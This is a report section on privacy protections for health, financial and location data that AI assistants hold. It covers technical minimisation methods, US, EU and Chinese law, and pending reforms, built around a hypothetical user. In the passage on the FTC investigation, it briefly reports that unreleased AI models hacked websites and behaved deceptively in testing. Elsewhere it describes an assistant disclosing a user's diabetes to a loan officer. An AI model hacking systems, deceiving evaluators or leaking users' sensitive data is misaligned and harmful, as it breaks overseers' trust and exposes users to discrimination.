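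The 8.0% figure also understates how much rewriting leaks, because it covers only details marked in advance as unnecessary. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed the rewrites more broadly, it found at least one privacy problem in 68.4% of them, most often a combination of clues that could identify someone. This may be too high, since some of those clues may have been necessary for the task. Another problem is that 6.6% of rewrites contained a sensitive detail the user had never mentioned, such as a pet Chihuahua added to a question about a sick child.

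**Selective memory** controls which stored facts the assistant can see. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps exact private values in a protected store and puts a vaguer version in the memory the assistant searches. The assistant might see that Dana owes "$10,000 to $20,000", for instance, and need her permission to retrieve the exact figure. The researchers tested this on 5,400 requests from 100 invented users. When a task needed only the user's preferences, 0.33% of answers contained an exact private value, compared with 16% when the model had the user's full history. When users refused permission, the rate was still about 1.2%.

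The system never asked for permission unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the tasks that required permission. It used 26% to 31% as much text as supplying the full history. This was slightly more than other memory systems used, but its answers were usually at least as good as theirs. When users allowed access to their data, the comparison with full history was closer, and one model completed the task at least as well as with full history only 45% of the time.

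A vague value doesn't count as a leak in this test, although a lender could find a range such as "$10,000 to $20,000" very useful. The method also hides little from the company, which holds both stores. In the experiment, a GPT-5.2 model read the original conversations to build the memories.

**Storing health and financial data separately** would keep Dana's diabetes out of most conversations about loans. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse this would make the answers, but it would probably be inconvenient, since OpenAI's testers asked most of their health questions outside the separate health section. Health advice can also depend on money. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries, includes the user's finances in the profiles for judging whether advice is safe.

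Separation also fails if the two sides exchange information freely, as the cooperating agents did in Wang and Jiang's tests. A stricter design would pass only a result between them. The health side could send the amount of Dana's essential monthly costs to the money side without revealing what those costs are for.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution Shield | That the question is about the user | The assistant's memory | 9–13% of queries became less useful |
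| Rewriting on the device | Details the task doesn't need | The company running the remote model | 13 points of medical accuracy with the best local model |
| Selective memory | Exact values | The assistant, unless the user agrees | Slightly more text than other memory systems; missed permission requests |
| Separate stores | Health facts from money tasks, and the reverse | The assistant in the other area | Not measured |
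| Device only | The whole question | The company | 19 points of medical accuracy with the best local model |

Dana could combine several of these. Selective memory looks the most useful if she mainly fears that her assistant will reveal too much to a lender, because it limits the information the assistant has when it writes. If she distrusts the company itself, only the methods that run on her device offer much protection.

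### Asking when a question calls for it

The main objection to minimisation is that nobody knows which facts an assistant will need to answer future questions. Dana's diabetes seemed irrelevant when she was chatting about debt, but it became relevant when she asked about fasting. A company can use this argument to justify storing everything, but an assistant can instead ask the user for a fact when it becomes relevant.

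Wu and colleagues built such a system, called RAISE. For sample questions, it searches for the order of follow-up questions that leads to the safest answers, and stores the results. When a user asks something new, it looks up similar cases and uses their follow-up questions as a guide. After each reply, the model assesses whether it has enough information to answer safely.

The average safety score across the six models was 2.86 with no personal facts. It rose to 3.56 when the model could ask for more information and decide when to stop, and to 3.77 with the full system, which added the stored question orders. The full system asked only 2.7 questions on average. Its gain of 0.91 points was about three quarters of the 1.21 points that models gained from the full profiles in the main experiment, though the two experiments started from slightly different baselines.

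The replies came from the scenarios' profiles, so the results don't show how often real users would refuse, lie or give up. A person who wants a quick answer about a diet may not welcome a question about self-harm. Refusing to answer can also reveal information, as it did for the simulated users without health insurance. Asking questions does little to limit data collection if the assistant stores every reply, so it should discard the replies by default once it has answered.

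Asking Dana for the relevant facts works well for both her questions. "Do you take insulin or any other medicine that lowers your blood sugar?" would identify the main danger of fasting, even for a new user with no profile. "Do you have any debts, and what interest do you pay on them?" would provide most of the information needed for the investment question. Her replies would also be current, while a stored balance could be months old.

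The method fails when the assistant doesn't realise it needs to ask. If someone who takes blood thinners asks for help with a headache without mentioning them, the assistant may suggest a painkiller that is unsafe to take with them. This is a good reason to let users store a few lasting safety facts, such as serious allergies, insulin use and blood thinners, much as some people wear a medical alert bracelet. Dana could write the list herself, leave out her income, debts and town, and let the assistant use it only for questions about food, medicine and exercise.

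## United States law on health, financial and location data

No general law in the United States requires a company to rely on a short safety list that Dana writes herself, which would keep most of her life out of the assistant's records. Congress has passed separate privacy acts for hospitals, banks and credit bureaus, but never a comprehensive one. About twenty states have their own general privacy laws.

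Most of the federal acts apply only to particular kinds of organisation, so a fact about Dana can lose its legal protection when it passes from one organisation to another, even though it is just as sensitive. Suppose she connects ChatGPT to sources that supply her latest blood sugar result from a hospital and, through Plaid, her $14,000 card balance from her bank.

### The lab result at the hospital

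At the hospital, Dana's result falls under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its privacy rule binds "covered entities", which are health plans, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and doctors, hospitals and pharmacies that bill electronically. It also binds their business associates, the outside companies, such as billing firms, that handle patient information for them. The hospital can use Dana's result to treat her, get paid and run its operations. It needs her written authorisation to sell the result or, in most cases, to use it for marketing. HIPAA allows some disclosures without her consent, for instance to comply with a court order.

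An AI company can be a business associate. OpenAI sells hospitals a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, which the law firm Epstein Becker Green says has HIPAA-compliant options. HIPAA covers OpenAI's copy of Dana's result if her doctor enters it there under the right contract, but not if Dana connects the same result to her own account, even though the company and possibly the model are the same.

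HIPAA also stops applying once a hospital has removed enough detail from a record, which it can show in two ways. An expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the hospital can delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, dates more specific than a year and most places smaller than a state, provided it doesn't actually know that someone could identify the patient from what remains. HIPAA then doesn't prevent the hospital from selling or publishing the records. The rule has no separate category for synthetic data, so a hospital that wants to release personas made from patient records has to show that they meet one of these two standards.

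Deleting the 18 identifiers would remove Dana's town, which helps a good deal, but leave her age and diagnosis. The hospital could also keep the first three digits of her zip code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. With the proportions used earlier for her town (one person in 80 aged 46, one in 200 with type 1 diabetes), an area of 20,000 would have about 1.25 people who match Dana. Most three-digit areas are much bigger, and one with 400,000 residents would have about 25. But a medical record usually contains more than an age and one diagnosis, and the list of identifiers dates from the early 2000s, long before language models could identify people from their posts for a few dollars each. Unlike a fixed list, an expert can take such attacks into account.

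### The lab result at the chatbot

HIPAA gives Dana a right to her records, and she can have the hospital send an electronic copy to an app of her choice. Under guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, HIPAA no longer protects that copy once it reaches an app that isn't run on the hospital's behalf, and the hospital isn't responsible for what the app does with it.

Privacy advocates criticised the first version of OpenAI's health feature when the company announced it in January 2026. In The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, called the loss of HIPAA protection for health data shared with ChatGPT dangerous. She said ChatGPT was "only bound by its own disclosures and promises" and its terms could change at any time. Andrew Crawford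 of the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted health data kept completely separate from ChatGPT's other memories, especially as OpenAI moved towards advertising. He also asked how the company would handle requests from the police.

OpenAI cited safeguards including extra encryption, isolation of health conversations and a commitment not to train its foundation models on them. Epstein Becker Green describes such protections as voluntary and contractual, and adds that courts could still demand the data.

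By July, OpenAI had replaced one of these safeguards, the separate health section, with permission prompts in ordinary chats. Someone who had signed up in January because of the separation would then have had to reconsider their decision.

Other laws apply to companies that HIPAA doesn't cover, so Geoghegan overstates the point if she means that no law limits what OpenAI does with the data. HIPAA also still covers the hospital's own copy.

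### Health privacy outside HIPAA

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the broadest of these laws, bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can break it by failing to keep a privacy promise, even one it didn't have to make. BetterHelp, an online therapy service, told users that it would keep their health information private. According to the FTC, it then disclosed users' email addresses, and the fact that they had sought therapy, to Facebook, Snapchat and others for use in advertising. In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million towards refunds and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

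Section 5 also limits what OpenAI can do by rewriting its terms. FTC staff warned AI companies in February 2024 that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow new uses of people's data could be unfair or deceptive. OpenAI could probably start training on future health chats if it said so clearly and asked for consent. Training on Dana's existing records without her consent would be much riskier.

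Section 5 still gives Dana fairly weak protection. The FTC normally can't fine a company for a first violation, and Dana can't sue under the section. It also protects Dana less when a company has made few promises about how it handles data.

The FTC can seek fines under its Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule covers companies outside HIPAA that offer a personal health record, meaning an electronic record that can draw health information from multiple sources and exists mainly for the individual's use. If someone acquires identifiable information from the record without the user's authorisation, the company has to notify the user within 60 days and also notify the FTC.

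The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers health data that a company shares without users' authorisation, as well as data exposed by hacking. The first case under it, in 2023, concerned GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had, without users' authorisation, shared information about their medications and health conditions with companies such as Facebook and Google. GoodRx paid $1.5 million and admitted no wrongdoing.

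ChatGPT seems to fit the definition when Dana has connected a hospital and Apple Health to it. An ordinary chat in which she types her result is a harder case, because a general chatbot isn't obviously a health record. Where the rule applies, it requires a company to report unauthorised disclosures, but it doesn't limit what the company may collect from Dana or infer about her.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most businesses since March 2024, goes further. Businesses need consent to collect health data that isn't necessary for a product the consumer requested. They need separate consent to share data when the product doesn't require it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Consumers can have their data deleted and can sue over violations, which they can't do under HIPAA.

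The act treats health information that a business infers from other data, including through machine learning, as health data. If ChatGPT concluded from Dana's questions about soup and cold storage that she has diabetes, that conclusion would count. Precise location data that suggests a visit for health care also counts. But the act protects only Washington residents and people whose data a business handles in Washington. It also exempts data governed by federal financial privacy law, so it might not cover the pharmacy charges on Dana's card statement.

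### The card balance from the bank to the chatbot

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA), which regulates "financial institutions", first covers Dana's card balance. Her bank must keep her information secure. It must also generally give her notice and a chance to opt out before sharing the information with outside companies, unless she requests or agrees to the sharing. Maarec (2025), in *Examining How Existing Federal Consumer Privacy Laws Apply*, says this exception makes most connections between banks and apps possible.

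If the recipient is also a financial institution, it may use the data only within the scope of Dana's consent, so it couldn't use her balance to build a marketing list. It must also follow the act's security requirements, known as the Safeguards Rule. Maarec points out that the limits on use might not apply if the recipient is not a financial institution. The act separately restricts passing the data on to other companies, but that restriction doesn't prevent the recipient from exploiting the data for its own purposes.

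Plaid very probably qualifies as a financial institution, because its business is transmitting financial data. American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users* quotes an analyst who calls Plaid "a safe shortcut" to the data that language models need. The connection may be safe, but Dana's protection after the data arrives depends on OpenAI's legal status.

There are reasonable arguments for and against the act covering OpenAI. Financial activities under the act include giving financial advice, and OpenAI has built a feature around people's bank accounts. But the FTC's rules cover only companies that are "significantly engaged" in such activities, and most of what ChatGPT does has nothing to do with money. If OpenAI did qualify, its regulator would probably be the FTC. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the FTC enforces the act against most institutions that have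 no other federal regulator, such as tax preparers and mortgage brokers.

In The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks*, Diana Kelley of the security company Noma warns that even a view-only connection is risky if someone takes over the user's ChatGPT account. The Safeguards Rule requires access controls to prevent this kind of intrusion. If OpenAI falls outside the rule, the FTC would have to argue that poor security was unfair or deceptive under Section 5.

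Classifying AI companies as financial institutions could also reduce privacy protection. GLBA allows states to pass stricter laws, but *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* reports that many state privacy laws exempt entire businesses that are subject to it. If an AI company were classified this way because one of its features reads bank statements, its health data could also be exempt from a state's general privacy law. Exempting only the financial data, as Washington's health act does, would make more sense.

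### When the data affects a loan

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives people more control over what others record about them. It covers consumer reports, which consumer reporting agencies supply to help others decide whether someone qualifies for credit, insurance or a job. The definition, which Maarec quotes, extends beyond debts to a person's character and "mode of living". An agency must follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate and must investigate when someone disputes an entry. If a lender turns Dana down because of a report, it must tell her so.

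Experian is a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and it can send Dana's report to ChatGPT on her written instructions. Receiving the report doesn't make OpenAI a consumer reporting agency, because an agency assembles or evaluates information to provide reports to third parties, and ChatGPT normally gives its answers to Dana herself. She therefore has no right under the act to dispute ChatGPT's mistaken note that she is rationing insulin.

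An assistant's provider could become subject to the act if it regularly compiled profiles for lenders and charged for them. Whether OpenAI's planned credit card applications inside ChatGPT would bring the company under the act depends on who assembles the information and what the lender receives.

The FCRA is also relevant to the letter in which Dana's assistant told a loan officer about her diabetes. It generally bars lenders from obtaining or using medical information to decide whether someone qualifies for credit. Under the accompanying regulation, the loan officer wouldn't break the law by receiving unsolicited information, but generally couldn't count the diabetes against Dana. The lender could consider a medical debt if it treated that debt no worse than any other. Dana therefore has a legal remedy for this leak in principle, but it would be hard to prove that the disclosure influenced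 the decision.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, religion, sex, marital status and age. Illness and disability aren't among them, though the Fair Housing Act covers disability in mortgage lending. Lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal if the applicant asks. Under the act's implementing regulation, the ban on discrimination also applies to anyone who regularly refers applicants to lenders, which could include an assistant that recommends loans. The act wouldn't apply to the differences that Choukhmane and colleagues found in GPT-5.2's advice to men and women, because investing in a fund isn't a credit transaction.

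In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed to stop treating a neutral lending practice as discrimination just because it harms one group more than another. The proposal matters for AI systems because a model can give women worse terms without anyone intending it.

### The suspended open banking rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial institutions to give customers their account data on request, subject to rules from the CFPB, as the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* explains. The CFPB's rule, issued in October 2024, was meant to settle much of the uncertainty about companies like OpenAI. It would have required banks to send data on deposit accounts and credit cards, including 24 months of transactions, to companies the customer had authorised, without charging those companies a fee.

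In return, an authorised company could have collected, used and kept only what was "reasonably necessary" to provide the product the customer had requested, and it would have had to follow the Safeguards Rule. Both duties would have applied even to companies that weren't financial institutions, so Dana wouldn't have needed to know whether OpenAI was one.

None of this is being enforced, because on October 29, 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing its open banking rule until it completes a new one (Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB's Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking*). The original first compliance deadline, April 1, 2026, passed without effect (Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026)). By early August 2026, the CFPB had sent a new proposal to the White House for review but had not published the text (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section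 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026)). Such a review ordinarily takes no more than 90 days, and a public comment period would follow.

The dispute over who may request the data could matter a great deal for AI assistants. Section 1033 allows requests from consumers and their "agents, trustees, or representatives" (Morrison Foerster, *On Reconsideration*, 2025). The 2024 rule treated a company as a representative if the customer had authorised it. The Kentucky judge read the section more narrowly, as covering someone in a fiduciary-like role who must act in the customer's interests (Payments Industry Intelligence, *Court freezes CFPB’s Open Banking rule as industry awaits rewrite*).

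ChatGPT would probably fail that test today. Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Record that ChatGPT doesn't have a professional adviser's obligations to protect clients' privacy and act in their best interests. A fiduciary requirement would suit assistants, because a company that owed Dana this duty couldn't steer her to an expensive lender in exchange for a fee. But banks asked for the requirement, and it would also let them refuse to share data with many of their competitors. People in the industry expected the new proposal to leave it out, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*.

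In the meantime, the terms of access are largely set by private contracts. JPMorgan Chase, for example, reached agreements with Plaid and similar companies after a dispute over access fees. Dana can still connect her bank, but she has no federal guarantee that the recipient will take only the data it needs.

Four members of the House of Representatives proposed a partial replacement in April 2026. Their bill, the *GUARD Financial Data Act* (2026), would limit the personal information that financial institutions collect or disclose to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for each purpose. It would generally require them to get consent before collecting or sharing sensitive information. Its right to deletion would cover only former customers, so Dana would have to leave a service before she could ask it to erase her data. The limit on collection would take effect two years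 after the bill became law.

### Location data and its buyers

Federal communications law requires phone companies to protect data on the location of their customers' phones. No federal statute gives the same general protection to location data held by an app. The FTC has filled part of this gap by bringing Section 5 cases against data brokers.

One of these cases, in 2024, was against InMarket, which had sorted people into advertising audiences based on where they went, including one called "wealthy and not healthy". The FTC's order banned InMarket from selling precise location data. Another order that year banned the broker X-Mode from selling or sharing data about visits to sensitive places, such as medical facilities. The FTC finalised a similar order against Gravy Analytics in January 2025, with limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

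These orders bind only the companies the FTC pursued. Other brokers can learn from them what the agency considers unfair, but if one of them sold a record of Dana's trips to a diabetes clinic, it would not be violating an order, and the FTC would have to open a new case.

The Justice Department's bulk data rule, in effect since April 2025, applies more widely but addresses a different threat. It restricts deals that would give China, Russia and a few other countries, or companies and people linked to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. It covers health or financial data on more than 10,000 people and precise location data from more than 1,000 devices, counted over 12 months. American companies may not sell such data to any of these parties, and must meet security requirements before hiring them as suppliers.

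This rule applies even to anonymised and encrypted data. That approach is much stricter than HIPAA's and better fits the evidence on re-identification. However, the rule wouldn't stop a broker from selling Dana's location data to a lender in Ohio.

### Maryland's strict-necessity standard

Most state privacy laws allow a company to use sensitive data if the consumer consents, so protection depends heavily on prompts that people may not read. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to companies' use of data since April 2026, is stricter. A company may collect, use or share sensitive data only if this is "strictly necessary" to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the consumer requested. It may not sell the data, even with consent.

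If Dana lived in Maryland, a company could easily justify letting its assistant use the fact that she has diabetes to answer the fasting question, but would struggle to justify using it in a job application. Deciding what counts as the requested service is difficult, because a company that describes its product as an assistant that knows its users can argue that nearly every fact is necessary. The word "specific" supports a narrower reading, in which each use needs its own justification. The state's attorney general, who enforces the act, will have to take a position on which reading applies.

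The Maryland act also has gaps that affect a mixed profile like Dana's. Its list of sensitive data includes health data and precise location but not income or debts, which fall under the looser standard of "reasonably necessary and proportionate". Information counts as health data when a company uses it to identify someone's health, so Dana's pharmacy charges would probably become sensitive only when an assistant drew a conclusion about Dana's health from them. The act also exempts financial institutions that are subject to GLBA, which might give an AI company a reason to become one.

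### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

Much of the protection outside hospitals and banks depends on the FTC, so its current investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI could matter for privacy. The investigation began in summer 2026, and in October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026)).

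Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC's demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies that it didn't name, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

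The public reports don't accuse either company of misusing health or financial data, and privacy looks like a minor part of the inquiry. The FTC built its case against BetterHelp by comparing what the company told users with what it did. To make the same comparison here, the agency would need both companies' policies and marketing, but a broad consumer protection demand would probably include those documents anyway. If it does make the comparison, it could examine the gap that Dash and colleagues found between OpenAI's statement about sensitive memories and the memories that ChatGPT stored.

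### Who holds the data, and what protects it

The table shows the main protections and gaps in December 2026. State laws appear only where they add something distinctive.

| Data | Holder | Main law | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab result | Hospital or its business associate | HIPAA | Doesn't cover records that meet the de-identification standard |
| Lab result | AI company, at Dana's request | FTC Act; probably the Health Breach Notification Rule; Washington and Maryland laws | No specific federal limit on collection or inference |
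| Diagnosis inferred from chats | AI company | FTC Act; Washington and Maryland laws | No general federal right to see, correct or delete it |
| Card balance | Bank | GLBA | Dana can send it to a company with weaker duties |
| Card balance | Plaid | GLBA, very probably | The court order suspends the stricter Section 1033 limits |
| Card balance | AI company, at Dana's request | FTC Act; GLBA if the company is a financial institution | Its status is unsettled, and the Section 1033 limits are suspended |
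| Credit report | Experian, then a lender | FCRA; Equal Credit Opportunity Act for the loan decision | Neither gives Dana a right to dispute a chatbot's private notes |
| Precise location | App or data broker | FTC Act; Washington and Maryland laws; bulk data rule for some foreign buyers | No general federal ban on sales within the US |

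## Law in the European Union and China

In the United States, Dana's lab result loses HIPAA's protection when she sends it from the hospital to a chatbot. If she lived in Vienna, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would cover the result at the hospital, at the AI company and at any data broker that bought it. The regulation applies to almost every organisation that handles information about people, including foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. How strict its rules are depends mainly on what the information reveals.

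China's Personal Information Protection Law follows the same basic design. For someone like Dana, the biggest difference between the two laws is how they treat financial data.

### Rules that apply to the whole profile

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Even a false guess about Dana is therefore personal data, like her date of birth. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, finances, behaviour or movements. An assistant that infers from Dana's questions about soup and cold storage that she has diabetes is profiling her. The regulation allows profiling, but the inference falls under the same rules as anything she typed.

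A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. The three that matter most for an assistant are the user's consent, the need to perform a contract with the user, and the company's "legitimate interests", provided that the user's interests don't outweigh them.

Purpose limitation requires the company to name a specific purpose when it collects data, and bars it from later using the data for an incompatible one. If Dana shared her card balance to get a budget, the company would probably need her consent before using the balance to choose credit card offers for her. Data minimisation limits the company to the data it needs for its purpose. The company must also be able to show that it complies, so a developer's records of tests to find which facts an answer needs would be useful evidence.

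Dana also has rights she can use against any company that holds her profile. It normally has a month to respond.

| Right | What Dana could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Get a copy of her chats, memories and the inferences about her | The copy mustn't harm other people's rights |
| Correction | Have the note about rationing insulin corrected | She may have to show that it is wrong |
| Erasure | Have her health data deleted after withdrawing consent | The company can keep what it needs for legal claims; the effect on trained models is unsettled |
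| Objection | Stop profiling that relies on legitimate interests | The company can continue if it has compelling reasons, except for direct marketing |

Dana's mother has these rights too. If Dana records her mother's breast cancer, her mother can ask the AI company what it holds about her. But she would have to know that the entry exists, and the company might struggle to confirm that she is the unnamed mother in Dana's account.

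### The gap between health and money

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organisations from using health data, one of its special categories, unless an exception applies. Hospitals have an exception for medical care, so whether the use is legal still depends partly on who holds the data. The realistic exception for a consumer chatbot is explicit consent. Dana would have to state clearly that she agrees to a specified use of her health data, and continuing to chat wouldn't be enough.

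This rule has not kept health information out of chatbots' memories. Dash and colleagues found a record of an Italian user's rheumatoid arthritis among ChatGPT's memories, most of which users had not asked it to save. Explicit consent seems unlikely to cover such a memory unless the user had given it elsewhere, such as on a settings page.

Debt and income aren't on Article 9's list, which consists largely of traits that have led to discrimination, such as religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. A company can therefore use Dana's $14,000 balance without her explicit consent if it has an ordinary legal ground, although purpose limitation, data minimisation and her rights still apply. This gives her debt less protection than her diagnosis, even though a dishonest lender could probably do more with the debt.

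Two narrower EU laws add some protection. Under the payment services directive of 2015, a company licensed to read people's bank accounts may use the data only for the service the customer explicitly requested. This resembles the American rule that a court has suspended. However, an AI company that received the data from the licensed company might have to follow only the GDPR. The newer consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, forbids lenders from using special category data to assess whether someone can repay a loan. If Dana's assistant mentioned her diabetes to a loan officer in Vienna, the officer would have to ignore it when assessing whether she could repay.

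### When ordinary data reveal an illness

Financial records can reveal a person's health, so the gap in legal protection between health and financial data is narrower than Article 9 of the GDPR suggests. The EU's highest court has decided three cases on when ordinary data count as special category data.

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU decided *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (case C-184/20). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests and published part of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A reader can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, and the court held that this was enough for Article 9 of the GDPR to apply, even though a name itself isn't special category data. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that the ruling covers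 any personal data that could indirectly reveal a sensitive trait, including health.

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned data that Facebook's owner collected about people's visits to other websites and apps. The court held that Article 9 applies if such data reveal a sensitive trait, regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was looking for it. If Dana had asked about carbohydrates because her son was diabetic, a note that she had diabetes would be wrong but would still be health data. The court added that if a company collects data together without separating the sensitive items from the rest, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

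The *Lindenapotheke* case (2024) involved a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. The court held that customers' orders were health data even when the medicine didn't need a prescription or might have been for somebody else. It required only a certain probability that the medicine was for the customer.

An order for insulin would therefore count as health data. A card payment is less clear, because it usually shows the pharmacy but not the product, and Dana might have bought toothpaste. The charge from a diabetes clinic and the order from a company that makes glucose sensors are much stronger evidence of diabetes. Under the Meta ruling, a company that imported her whole bank statement would then need explicit consent for all of it. OpenAI applies looser rules to bank data than to medical records, which would be hard to defend in the EU.

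Some people think the court reads the special categories too broadly. CIPL's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), a report from a data policy think tank, argues that an overly broad reading diverts limited compliance resources from the risks that matter to people. Almost any shopping list could hint at an illness, so companies might have to ask for explicit consent constantly. One alternative would be to apply Article 9 only when a company draws or uses such an inference. But two years of pharmacy payments stored in a database would then have no special protection, even though a thief or a new owner could draw the inference later.

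### Credit scores

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless they explicitly consent, a contract requires the decision, or a specific law allows it. Credit agencies used to argue that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender had refused someone credit after the German agency SCHUFA scored them. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

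Suppose an assistant estimates that Dana has a 30% chance of getting a loan. If only Dana sees the estimate, it isn't a decision about her. But if the assistant sends it to a lender that nearly always follows such estimates, the company that runs the assistant has probably made an automated decision about her. The company would then need one of the exceptions, and Dana could usually demand human review and contest the result. If the assistant used her diabetes to make the estimate, the company would normally need her explicit consent for that as well.

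She could also ask for an explanation. In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

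### Personas made from records

Suppose a clinic turns Dana's record into a persona, replaces her name with a code and sends the persona to a developer. The persona is pseudonymised data because the clinic keeps a key that links the code to Dana. Whether the persona is still personal data depends on who holds the persona.

The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) addressed this question in a dispute that followed the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, said the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

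According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the recipient, but that the duty to inform people applies when the data are collected. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had the key to re-identify people, so it had to tell them that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls this a relative approach because the same file can be personal data for one organisation and not for another.

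Dana's persona therefore remains personal data for the clinic, which has to tell her about the developer. It is also personal data for the developer if anyone could identify her by means "reasonably likely" to be used, considering the cost, time and technology involved. Language models have made this test stricter in practice by making identification easier, so a file that counted as anonymous five years ago may now be personal data even if no one has changed it. A developer who receives Dana's town, age and diagnosis can hardly claim that finding her would take too much effort.

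A synthetic population generated from many patients' records is more likely to be anonymous. But the GDPR sets no numerical threshold for anonymity, such as a value of ε. Training the generator also uses health data, which requires an exception under Article 9. The trained generator could also count as personal data. In a 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant.

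A digital twin of Dana would be personal data for any company that knew it imitated her, and also health data if it reflected her diabetes. An entirely invented persona falls outside the GDPR unless the language model that wrote it copied details about a real person.

### The proposals to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two sets of amendments under the name Digital Omnibus. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules*, one set covers the GDPR and other data laws, and the other covers the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act amendments have been in force since July 2026, but the GDPR amendments are still a proposal.

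The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on the GDPR amendments on October 21, 2026. The table is based mainly on KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

| Subject | GDPR now | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Any information about an identifiable person | Same wording; a new article says pseudonymised data aren't personal for a third party that can't identify the person |
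| Using ordinary personal data for AI | Companies often rely on legitimate interests, but the law doesn't mention AI | The law would name AI and accept legitimate interests as a ground |
| Health data in AI training sets | Needs an exception under Article 9 | New exception for data that are there incidentally; companies must delete what they find or, if they can't, keep it out of the model's answers |
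| Reporting breaches to regulators | Within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 96 hours, and only if the risk is likely to be high |

The Commission had wanted to go further and change the definition of personal data. Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) describes this as an attempt to align the definition with the court's latest case law. Regulators disagreed, and the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* says the change would go clearly beyond the court's rulings and significantly narrow what counts as personal data.

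Much of this dispute is about what happens when one party passes data to another. Under the Commission's text, Dana's persona would not become personal data for the developer merely because the developer might later pass it to someone who could identify her, such as a lender in her town. Under the Council's version, passing the persona to such a lender would again count as handling personal data. The Council's rule is better for Dana, because she is most at risk from people who already know something about her.

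Supporters of the AI clause mainly want legal certainty. KIberblick points out that companies already train models on the basis of legitimate interests, but that the legality of this has been disputed. The EDPB accepts this ground in some cases and considers a special provision unnecessary. Other advocates of reform think the Council has been too timid. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised an earlier draft for leaving too much interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

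The strongest criticism comes from noyb, a campaign group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* argues that the clause would make AI companies' interests generally prevail over people's privacy, even for people who were never their customers and for chats written decades ago. KIberblick reads the clause differently, because the existing ground of legitimate interests requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people affected. This reading seems more likely to be right, but a law that names AI as an acceptable interest would still make it harder for Dana's interests to prevail.

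The group's argument about the safeguards is stronger. The Council's text mentions the right to object, but that right already applies whenever a company relies on legitimate interests. It also helps only people who know that a company has their data.

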